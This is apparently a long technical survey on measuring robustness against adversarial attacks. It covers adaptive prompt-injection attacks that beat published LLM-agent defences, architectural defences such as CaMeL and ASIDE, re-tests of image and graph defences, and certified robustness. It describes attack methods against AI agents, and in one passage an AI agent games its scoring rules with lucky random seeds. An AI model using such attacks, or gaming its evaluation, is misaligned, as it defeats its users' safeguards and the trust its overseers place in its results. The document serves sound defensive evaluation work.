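An attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker with the weights can compute how the embeddings should change, but the result rarely matches a real token, so the attacker has to use a nearby one. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, uses 512 queries in each of 500 steps to find just 20 tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes such attacks as still unreliable and recommends attacks that rewrite the text directly. A failed gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

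Text also has no agreed perturbation budget. Attackers can usually write what they like, so the tester limits where the text appears, how long it is and how many attempts the attacker gets. The tester can plot attack success against the number of attempts instead of accuracy against ε.

Success is also harder to judge. The judge models discussed in the first section made many mistakes on attacked outputs, and an attack that optimises a score will exploit such mistakes. In one test in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attack raised its score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This did not show any weakness in the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. With agents, a program can often check the outcome directly, for example by looking in a simulated outbox for the email the attacker wanted sent, but those checks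 sometimes failed and human judges had to settle disputed cases.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used gradient attacks, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model on its own successes), an evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts, and a competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

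Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent encounters text written by an attacker while carrying out a user's request. AgentDojo's built-in static attack uses a fixed template, while the search attack could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
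| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
| Relies on a secret the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

An attack can succeed much more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

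The detectors also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Adding PIGuard to an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 74% to 39%.

### Training on known attacks

StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for untrusted data. Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks by training a model so that its internal activations are disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. All three train the model on a collection of attacks, in the hope that it will also learn to resist new ones.

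That hope failed in all three cases. Reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every test, mostly with text disguised as instructions from the system's operator, and had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a separate study that had also reached 100% against both released Circuit Breakers models, by making three changes to the developers' own attack, an attack that altered the embeddings directly.

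Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attack. The search attack reached 96%. The study also tested Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Meta SecAlign was made, so we can see what the training added:

| Model, with no other defence | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
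| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |

(The 5% differs from the developers' 2% because the study used only some of AgentDojo's scenarios.)

The training seems to remove six-sevenths of the risk under the static attack, but it protects only about three more scenarios out of 80 under the search attack. That difference isn't statistically significant under the exact paired test from the section on fair comparisons. The typical successful attack took 37 queries after the training instead of 14, which may deter some attackers, but 37 queries is still very few.

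The researchers compare these failures with adversarial training on images, where training against weak or precomputed attacks also failed and only methods that search for new attacks during training gave real robustness. A fixed collection of attacks replaces the inner maximisation in the min-max problem from the first section, so the model can learn to resist those attacks without resisting any others.

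Developers have since tried training on more varied attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains models on many successful rewordings of attacks. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, six adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for Meta SecAlign. But these attacks are a weak test of a defence, because they succeeded only about 32% of the time without one. The search attack in the 2025 study succeeded in 75% to 100% of scenarios against undefended models, though the models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The 2.9% average also understates the risk, because an attacker can choose the best of the six attacks, which succeeded 7.5% of the time.

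*SecPO* (2026) changes the objective used in adversarial training against prompt injection. In white-box tests on an eight-billion-parameter model, the new objective lowered GCG's success rate from 8.7% to 5.8% but raised another attack's rate from 9.7% to 10.6%. Any gain over the older objective therefore seems to depend on the attack.

### People and algorithms

In the competition, people tried to trick agents in 40 challenges for a share of $20,000, and each challenge was beaten by at least one person. In the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare the participants with the search attack, the participants together beat all 29, while the search attack beat 69% within 800 queries.

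This comparison favours the humans, because up to 500 people worked on each scenario and the search attack ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than it. A typical participant therefore did worse than the algorithm, but a large group found weaknesses that it missed. A developer who can't organise a competition can still spend a few days attacking the defence by hand, as the researchers recommend.

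The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence in such a competition. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, although Spotlighting probably didn't make the agent easier to attack. The result comes from one scenario, and participants differed in skill and could submit variations of an attack that already worked. MELON cut the success rate from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants still found 69 successful attacks on MELON across all the models.

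The study has other limits. It tested the defences on different benchmarks, so its figures can't be used to rank them. The search attack had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not, and the researchers accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks. The results show that determined attackers can beat these defences, but they don't show how often ordinary attackers would.

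### How a test result ages

A language model's measured robustness can fall as attacks improve, even if the model doesn't change. *Claudini*, presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, asked AI agents to improve attack algorithms. In one test, the attacker had the weights of Meta SecAlign 70B and tried to make the model output a chosen word instead of following a harmless instruction. The best existing automated attack, after careful tuning, succeeded in 82% of 50 cases. The agents' best attacks succeeded in all 50.

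A tester who used the best published attack would have concluded that Meta SecAlign resisted 18% of the time, but the agents' algorithms reduced that figure to zero. The agents developed these algorithms on three smaller, unrelated models, and the researchers then ran the finished versions on Meta SecAlign using its weights.

In another test, the agents targeted a model from OpenAI that screens messages for violations of a safety policy. The best existing attack got 48% of 40 dangerous requests past it, and the best new one got 80%. The margins of error are about 12 to 15 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

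Most of the gains came from combining and tuning known ideas. This makes the result more worrying for defenders, because it suggests that published attacks could be made much stronger. The researchers argue that every new defence should at least withstand this kind of automated research. But their attacks need gradients, so they don't apply directly to models whose weights are secret.

The agents also needed supervision. After running out of real improvements, one began to exploit the scoring rules, for example by searching for lucky random seeds. Its score improved on the training target but not on the held-out ones, so a tester who uses agents should keep some targets hidden from them.

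### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Another approach is to limit the consequences if a model is fooled. Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed the best-known design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

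Suppose a moderator at the online marketplace asks an agent to read the day's complaints and email a summary to a colleague. Before any model reads the complaints, CaMeL writes a program to fetch them, summarise them and send the summary. A banned seller who hides instructions in a complaint therefore can't add a step that restores their account. The seller may still be able to distort the summary, because the second model has to read the complaint to write it.

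Its guarantee also depends on the rules. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the payee's account number comes from the bill. A rule that accepts the number lets a forged bill redirect the payment, but rejecting it stops the agent from paying the bill. Some requests, such as "do everything on my to-do list", don't specify the actions, so the first model can't write the full program in advance.

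The design also needs better documentation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that developers must describe the output format of every tool, because the program has to process a tool's output before anyone has seen it. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

The 2025 study left out CaMeL because the agent's steps didn't depend on untrusted text in most of the chosen scenarios, so attacks on CaMeL were bound to fail there. The study suggested testing such designs on tasks where the steps do depend on untrusted text.

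Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested CaMeL and nine other defences with an adaptive attack. A language model had six rounds to improve each injection and learned only how often it succeeded. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the attack succeeded 52.4% of the time when there was no defence. These are some of the results for the same agent:

| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
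|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Removes injections | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls to a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models tested it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence. DRIFT lowered that share by 18 points on GPT-4o mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent, which limits the agent's permissions, lowered it by at most seven points, and the adaptive attack succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o mini. A developer might reasonably prefer Progent if a small remaining risk is acceptable.

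The attack success rate also depended on the type of task. Without a defence, the static attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded 43% of the time when the user specified everything, 64% when the agent had to look up details, and 88% when the agent had to find out what to do from the text. Testers should report each type of task separately, because a single average hides these differences.

The attacker in this test didn't know which defence was in place, so the results don't show how CaMeL would fare against someone who studies its rules and looks for a gap. Kerckhoffs's principle requires testing against that kind of attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) repeated and extended an adaptive test of Progent, and found that the fixed attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6%. These results are preliminary and come from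 three runs, and the adaptive attack may have done worse simply because it was poorly designed.

Open-ended work may be the main obstacle to using defences that restrict an agent's actions. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), these defences resisted adaptive attacks better than most others, but agents using them completed very few tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended work.

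Simple checks outside the model can work well when the goal is narrow. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary code that checked the model's answers before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works for a known secret, but it's much harder to write one that recognises every harmful action.

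### Marking untrusted text inside the model

A conventional language model gives a word the same embedding whether it appears in the user's request or in a stranger's email. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, proposed giving it a different embedding in each. Their design leaves instructions unchanged and rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees:

$$(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4,\dots)\;\mapsto\;(-x_2,\,x_1,\,-x_4,\,x_3,\dots).$$

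In ASIDE, the surrounding software determines which text counts as data, so an attacker can't remove the rotation applied to that text's embeddings by changing the wording. But the model still has to learn what the rotation means, so ASIDE, unlike CaMeL, doesn't guarantee that planted instructions will have no effect.

The experiments isolate the design choice well, because the researchers trained six models with and without the rotation on the same ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. The versions without it used markers and a prompt to separate instructions from data. ASIDE cut the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of instructions planted in text, and from 45% to 36% on a harder set. The benefit varied by model, and one became slightly more vulnerable on the harder set, rising from 45.3% to 50.2%. In another experiment, the model followed planted instructions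 nearly twice as often when the researchers removed the rotation from those instructions alone, which is good evidence that the rotation itself helps.

Most models remained about as useful, but these tests involved single exchanges without tools. *Heads of Security* (2026) adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and measured an attack success rate of 8.7%. The adapted model became worse at using tools, a serious drawback for an agent.

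ASIDE's developers tested it only on fixed sets of attacks, the kind of test that made StruQ and Meta SecAlign look safe. A better test would optimise the planted text against the rotated model. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) ran such a test on a related design that labels every token with its source. Two white-box attacks ran for 2,000 steps each, and the design cut their success rates to less than a tenth. The paper argues that the attacker has no gradient that could change a token's label. But the attacker only needs to change the model's answer, which the text can still influence. The attacks also looked for one string that would work on many prompts, and a string made for a single prompt might do better.

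Separating instructions from data can't stop attacks by the user, because the user's own text counts as an instruction. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model with this kind of design resisted 84.6% of indirect attacks, up from 2.8% without it. The model resisted only 32% to 37% of direct attacks and attacks spread over a long conversation, roughly double the share without the design.

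### Why attempts must be counted

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports results for one attempt and for 15. The test used 1,130 prompt injections that people had found in a competition and that worked on several models. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$. The last column shows this calculation:

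| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The measured figures are lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose 22% of scenarios are vulnerable, each attempt on them succeeds 14% of the time, and the rest are safe. A single attempt then succeeds 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeds about 20% of the time, close to the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. After 100 attempts the rate would still be about 22%, whereas the formula for independent attempts predicts 96%. Finding the rate for 100 attempts reliably therefore requires making all 100.

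The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figure within 100 would have been 99%. The test used different attacks from those used on Opus 5, so the two models' figures can't be compared directly.

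The attacker's success rate also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In a coding test, an attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. With detectors that inspect tool results, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, and the number of scenarios with at least one success fell to four.

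Opus 5 resists prompt injection much better than Opus 4.8. With the same settings and no detectors, 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, in 23 scenarios. In a browser test with ten attempts per scenario, the share of successful attempts fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls preventing prompt injection impossible in general, but sees real progress in specific cases.

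These results come from the company that makes the Claude models, and some of the tests are weaker than a fully adaptive attack. The 1,130 injections were fixed in advance, and the coding attacker had practised on older models. In the computer-use test, where the attacker optimised directly against the test cases, 0.54% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

One test isn't enough to rank the models reliably either. In the test with 15 attempts, Claude Mythos 5 came second to Opus 5, at 2.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse, at 5.9%. In the browser test, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

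With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which also block dangerous tool calls, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. This result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

Even a very low success rate can matter when attacks are easy to repeat, and one message planted on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. At a success rate of 0.2%, 10,000 encounters with such messages would produce an average of 20 successful attacks, whether or not the attempts are independent.

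## How far to trust a reported figure

Most robustness figures come from the people who built the defence. Outside researchers have re-tested many of these defences, usually with lower results. A re-test can only lower a figure, so some developers also look for a proof that establishes a minimum level of robustness.

### The record of re-tests

Three of the four main re-tests cover image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences in 2018. In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences one by one.

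Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, did the same for seven defences of networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. The attacker adds or deletes links, within a budget set as a share of all the links.

The table gives examples from each study. Each pair of image results uses the same perturbation budget, but budgets differ between rows.

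| Re-test | Defence | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |
| Athalye and colleagues | PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Athalye and colleagues | Image transformations | Over 60% | 0% |
| Croce and Hein | Adversarial training (the Mądry model) | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Croce and Hein | A 2019 model by Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 26.93% |
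| Croce and Hein | A 2019 classifier of handwritten digits | 64.25% | 0.00% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Mixup Inference, which blends images before classifying | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | One adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues | Seven graph defences, average score | 100 | About 60 |

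The last row is an index that scores each defence over a range of attack budgets. Mujkanovic and colleagues calculated it first with the usual attacks, which are built on an undefended network, and then with attacks fitted to the defence. The fitted attacks lowered the score by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network.

The drop from a reported figure to a retested one varies too much for a reader to apply a standard discount. Croce and Hein's main results list 46 of the models they tested, and AutoAttack's figures were on average about 10 points below the developers'. But only two models lost between 7 and 15 points. Ten lost more than 15, and the other 34 lost less than 7 or nothing. Sampling error may explain some of the small drops, because some developers had used only part of the test set.

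### How the re-testers chose their targets

Researchers who re-test defences in the hope of publishing a successful attack have a reason to pick ones that look weak, and failed attacks may never be published. If this happened often, published re-tests would exaggerate how badly defences perform.

Athalye and colleagues limited the problem by covering all nine unproved white-box defences at one conference. One of these was a method for analysing adversarial examples, which its developers had not intended as a defence.

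Tramèr and colleagues chose papers from three leading conferences and kept only one for each basic idea. They say they reported every defence they initially selected, including one they had expected to survive, the set of detectors in the table. But choosing one defence per idea gives unusual ideas more weight than variations on adversarial training, so 13 failures out of 13 does not give the failure rate for defences in general.

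The graph study gives the best evidence on selection. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by how they work and picked seven, mostly highly cited ones with public code, before running any experiments. The drops they found therefore can't be the result of choosing targets after seeing which ones failed. The drops were large even though they tuned each defence to resist their attacks better without losing clean accuracy. However, the study left out robust training, a category with ten of the 49 defences. It includes adversarial training, which has held up best on images.

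Croce and Hein could not test every model they sought, because several developers did not reply or could not supply a model or code. If developers who doubted their own results were less willing to share, the untested models would have done worse than the tested ones.

### What the record implies for a new defence

Past results suggest that the reported figure for a new variation on adversarial training will drop by about another point if its developers have already run AutoAttack. If only the developers of a new mechanism have attacked it, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to the one they claim.

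Developers' own tests with adaptive attacks are only mildly reassuring. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet all 13 defences they attacked lost accuracy, as did most of the 12 language-model defences re-tested in 2025.

The record doesn't show that any particular new defence will fail, and a defence with an inflated figure may still have some effect. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Without adversarial training, it kept 35% accuracy under its developers' attack and 15% under a better one. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked the trained classifier without the reconstruction step and could not get its accuracy below 10%, apparently because training on damaged images had made it slightly robust.

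### Limits from below

Let certified accuracy $C(f)$ be the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which someone has proved that no allowed change alters the answer. The true robust accuracy $R(f)$ lies between this share and the accuracy $R_a(f)$ under any attack $a$ that keeps to the budget:

$$C(f)\;\le\;R(f)\;\le\;R_a(f).$$

The lower and upper limits on a model's true accuracy under attack are sometimes close together. Croce and Hein attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that its developers had trained to be provably robust at a budget of 0.3. Its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true figure lies between these two values, which are 0.64 points apart. The developers had reported 96.38% under their own attack, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

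### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a robustness proof that works for any classifier once it is smoothed. The smoothed classifier adds different random noise to each of many copies of the image, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common answer. The noise on each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

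Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ on a noisy copy, and every other answer has at most $p_B$. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

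The proof assumes the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. Changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount, and the most copies cross the classifier's boundary when it is flat and at right angles to the shift. If 90% of the copies start on the correct side, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. More than half of the copies stay on the correct side until the image has moved that far.

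A change with an ℓ2 size of 0.64 could move every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about three levels. The standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 size of up to $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx1.74$, so a radius of 0.64 doesn't cover every change within that budget.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it and uses a cautious lower limit. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image and allows a 0.1% chance of error. At $\sigma=0.5$, 9,000 matching answers would give a radius of about 0.61. Even if all 10,000 answers matched, the lower limit on $p_A$ would be 99.93%, which gives a radius of 1.60. This method therefore could not certify any image at 8/255 without more noise or more copies.

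More noise allows a larger certified radius but obscures more of the image. With noise of 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, and the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, the best noise level was 1.0, which gave 12% certified accuracy and 44% clean accuracy. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, which has to process many noisy copies of an image for each answer.

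### Interval and Lipschitz methods

Interval methods go through a network layer by layer and calculate the lowest and highest value each unit could take under any allowed change to the image. If these ranges guarantee that the correct class still scores highest, the image is certified.

These ranges are often too wide because the calculation ignores how units depend on each other. Suppose two units both equal $x$, which the attacker can vary between −1 and 1, and a third unit computes their difference. The result is always zero, but the interval method gives a range of −2 to 2. Such errors build up over many layers, so developers train networks specifically to keep the ranges narrow. Exact verification would avoid the errors, but it is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on every large network.

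Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain a method that needs only one run of the network. A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how far the network's scores can move for each unit of change in the image. Under the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two highest scores. With $L=1$ and a lead of 0.9, the radius is again about 0.64.

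It is hard to find a small enough upper limit $L$ on a network's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid limit, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer stretches its first input tenfold and shrinks its second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but multiplication gives 10 × 10 = 100 and a radius a hundred times too small.

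Developers therefore build networks from layers that preserve distances, which keeps the product at 1. Most of these networks had no more than 32 million parameters until *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a way to train the layers with less computation and scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, the design raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks.

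### Certified and attacked accuracy compared

| Data and budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 93.32% | 93.96% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 76.8% | At least 87.28% | No |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 3 | 12% | 28.3% | No |

The certified CIFAR-10 figure is the highest that Hu and colleagues list for earlier models, and they report improving on it. The 87.28% is the record at a larger ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and the same model's accuracy under attack would be at least as high at a smaller budget. The ImageNet figures date from 2019 and 2020.

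The best model in Bunzel's comparison has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz methods as the clear leaders in certified accuracy at 8/255.

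When certified accuracy and accuracy under attack come from the same model, the gap between them consists of safe images that the method can't certify and vulnerable images on which the attack failed. When the figures come from different models, the gap also reflects how good each model is. For example, the certified ImageNet model had 44% clean accuracy and the attacked one had 55.3%.

A certified figure for design A proves that A is more robust than design B only if the figure is higher than B's accuracy under attack. The ImageNet figures therefore don't show which model is more robust. The smoothed model's true robust accuracy is between 12% and 44%, and the adversarially trained model's is between zero and 28.3%.

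Running an attack on a certified model also helps catch mistakes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses AutoAttack in this way, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both figures for its models. If an attack within the budget changes the answer on any certified image, either the proof or the attack code is wrong or, with randomised smoothing, the sampling may have been unlucky. The check is worth making, since a benchmark cited in *Auto-ART* exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

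### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified too. Certified accuracy counts a test image only if its certified answer is also correct, but a system in use has no correct labels to check its answers against.

*Position* (2025) notes that a certification method will issue certificates for attacked images as well as clean ones. If an ivory seller's altered photograph gets past a marketplace's filter, the method may certify that no further small change would make the filter block it. The marketplace therefore can't treat a certificate as evidence that a photograph is unaltered.

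### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that an expert can break may still be useful if most attackers would not put in the effort. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to develop a first working attack on one graph defence and three days to develop one on another. They add that real attackers are unlikely to know everything about the model and its data.

Athalye and colleagues reject longer attack time as an argument for robustness. If two defences differ only in that an attack takes one second on the first and ten on the second, they say, the second is no more robust. They are right about robust accuracy, which depends on whether harmful changes exist. But whether an attacker will bother to find one depends on money and time.

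Let $F$ be the cost of developing an attack, $N$ the number of successes it is used for, $c$ the cost of each attempt and $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, each success costs the attacker on average

$$\frac{F}{N}+\frac{c}{p}.$$

Suppose getting an ivory listing past the filter is worth $200 to a seller. Developing the attack takes three days and costs $3,000. Each attempt costs $5, because the marketplace closes an account after one rejected upload. One attempt in ten succeeds, so the attempts cost $50 per success. For a seller with ten listings, development adds $300 per listing, and the total of $350 makes the attack unprofitable. If that seller shares the code with others and they use it for 1,000 listings between them, development adds only $3 per listing, and the total of $53 makes the attack profitable for all of them.

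Development costs therefore protect a system only until someone shares the attack. The cost of each attempt is harder to avoid. The marketplace could deter sellers who share the code by reducing the success rate to about 2.5% or making each attempt cost about $20.

Someone who defends a design on these grounds has to measure several things:

- the success rate per attempt and over many attempts, for an attacker who knows the defence;
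- the time that several skilled teams need to develop a working attack, since the fastest team matters most;
- how well the same attack works on other inputs and on a retrained model;
- all of these without the defence, to show what it adds;
- the cost to honest users, such as wrongly blocked photographs.

The measurements also go out of date. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that they could reuse their methods to break later defences quickly. AI agents can already attempt some of this work for a few dollars.

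### A checklist for papers and suppliers' claims

Each of these questions would have helped to catch a real failure. Unless stated otherwise, the examples come from Tramèr and colleagues.

1. **Is the figure plausible?** One defence reportedly had over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit.
2. **Did the attack include the whole defence?** Mixup Inference seemed to add about 15 points of robust accuracy. An attack that included its blending step left 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the defence.
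3. **Did the attack run for long enough?** The developers' attack on the diverse ensemble stopped after ten steps, and the claimed accuracy of 48% later fell to zero.
4. **Does an attack with no limit on the change always succeed?** The developers of a detector for altered speech recordings ran such an attack, and it sometimes failed. A better attack succeeded every time and needed changes only slightly larger than on an undefended system.
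5. **Has anyone else checked the attack code?** One team's version of PGD omitted the step that takes the sign of the gradient. It succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and over 32% with another, a gap large enough to suggest a fault.
6. **Does the model give the same answer twice?** A classifier with random components misread unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could simply resubmit the same image.
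7. **Does the comparison include plain adversarial training?** ME-Net combined with adversarial training had 32% robust accuracy, while adversarial training alone gave the same architecture over 40%.
8. **Can outsiders test the model?** Croce and Hein could not obtain some models at all. One that they could test fell from 64.25% to zero.
9. **If there is a proof, what exactly does it cover?** The supplier should name the model, the norm and the radius, and should attack the certified images too, given the bugs found in verification programs.
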